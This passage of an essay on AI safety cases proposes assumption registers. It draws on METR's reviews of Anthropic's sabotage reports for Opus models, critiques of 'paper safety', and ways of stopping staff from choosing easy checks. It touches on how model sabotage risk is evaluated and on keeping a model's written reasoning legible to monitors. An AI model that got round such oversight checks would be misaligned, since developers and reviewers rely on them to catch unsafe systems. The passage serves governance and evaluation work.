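Assumptions are usually less sensitive than the evidence for them. For example, an attacker or a competitor would learn nothing useful from the assumption that "AI research is an early proxy for other kinds of research". A regulator could therefore require developers to publish almost all of their assumptions and show the supporting evidence only to reviewers. The public would still have to rely on the reviewers' judgement about the evidence, but would know which assumptions the reviewers had assessed.

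### The charge of paperwork

None of this helps if a safety case only confirms a decision the company has already made. Safety engineers call this "paper safety". Feakins and colleagues cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who criticises safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects" and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to look for reasons to believe it.

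Feakins and colleagues agree that AI safety cases could have this problem, but they propose starting them earlier. In established practice, engineers start the case when they start the design, use it to gather evidence about risks, and keep it up to date until the system goes out of service. A developer that starts this early might change a model's training to limit its knowledge of biological weapons, or reject a design whose reasoning people can't follow. A team that starts just before release can do little more than approve the model, delay it or add safeguards.

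This only partly answers Greenblatt. Starting early gives a team more chances to act on a safety case, but the team can also produce years of paperwork that nobody uses, as with the Nimrod's original safety case, which its operators didn't know about.

METR's experience supports both sides. Its reviews of Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 covered models that customers were already using, so they came too late to affect the original release decisions. Much of what changed was documentation. Between February and March 2026, for example, Anthropic's revisions to the sabotage report led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones.

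But the checklist also led to a discussion of how Anthropic trains its models. METR had recommended avoiding unnecessary training pressure on written reasoning, and by the end of the 2025 review Anthropic had suggested steps in that direction for future models. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to have this kind of effect, though it came too late for Opus 4.

### Would a register help?

An assumption register could easily go unread. One test of its value is whether it would have caught the problems METR found.

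| Problem | Would a register have helped? |
|---|---|
| The claim about other developers using Claude disappeared | Yes, if deleting an entry requires a reason |
| Anthropic didn't define what misbehaviour would count against its claim | Yes, because the threshold would be blank |
| Anthropic didn't argue for AI research as an early proxy | Yes, because the derivation would be blank |
| The answer on training pressure was wrong | Only by recording the failure after somebody found it |
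| A missing survey answer became a "no" | No, because someone had to read the original answers |

A register is good at exposing blanks and deletions. It can't replace a reviewer who asks for the details behind an answer.

A register could also make audits more meaningful. Cotra argues that people are talking about verifying and auditing AI companies before the science is ready, because companies don't make structured, standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify or falsify. A register wouldn't supply the missing science, but each entry would be a claim that could be proved wrong. METR recommended something similar in 2025, when it urged Anthropic to make more predictions about its models' performance in advance. In March 2026, METR still found relatively few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks Opus 4.6 could complete.

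If a safety case had 100 assumptions and each entry took half a day to write and maintain, the register would add ten working weeks for one person, not counting any checks. The practitioners who saw In²Test liked the idea much more than the prospect of using it. A developer should probably limit full entries to assumptions that would change a decision if they were false, and simply list the rest.

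Recording failed checks is the best safeguard against a register becoming mere paperwork, because a document written to confirm a decision is unlikely to contain any. Suppose a register shows 50 checks and no failures. If each check independently had a 90% chance of passing, there would be only about a 0.5% chance of seeing no failures. Either the assumptions were much safer than a 90% pass rate implies, or the checks were too easy. If managers reward registers with no failures, staff will choose easy checks, so an outside reviewer should select some entries and repeat their checks without warning.

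A failure must also have consequences that the developer can't renegotiate afterwards. Suppose an entry requires stronger safeguards once AI doubles the pace of a company's research. Brinsa reports that METR's main benchmark analysis put Anthropic's pace at about 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. The company would have to act if the entry refers to the top of the range, but not if it refers to the central estimate. The developer should choose which figure counts before anyone has seen the results.
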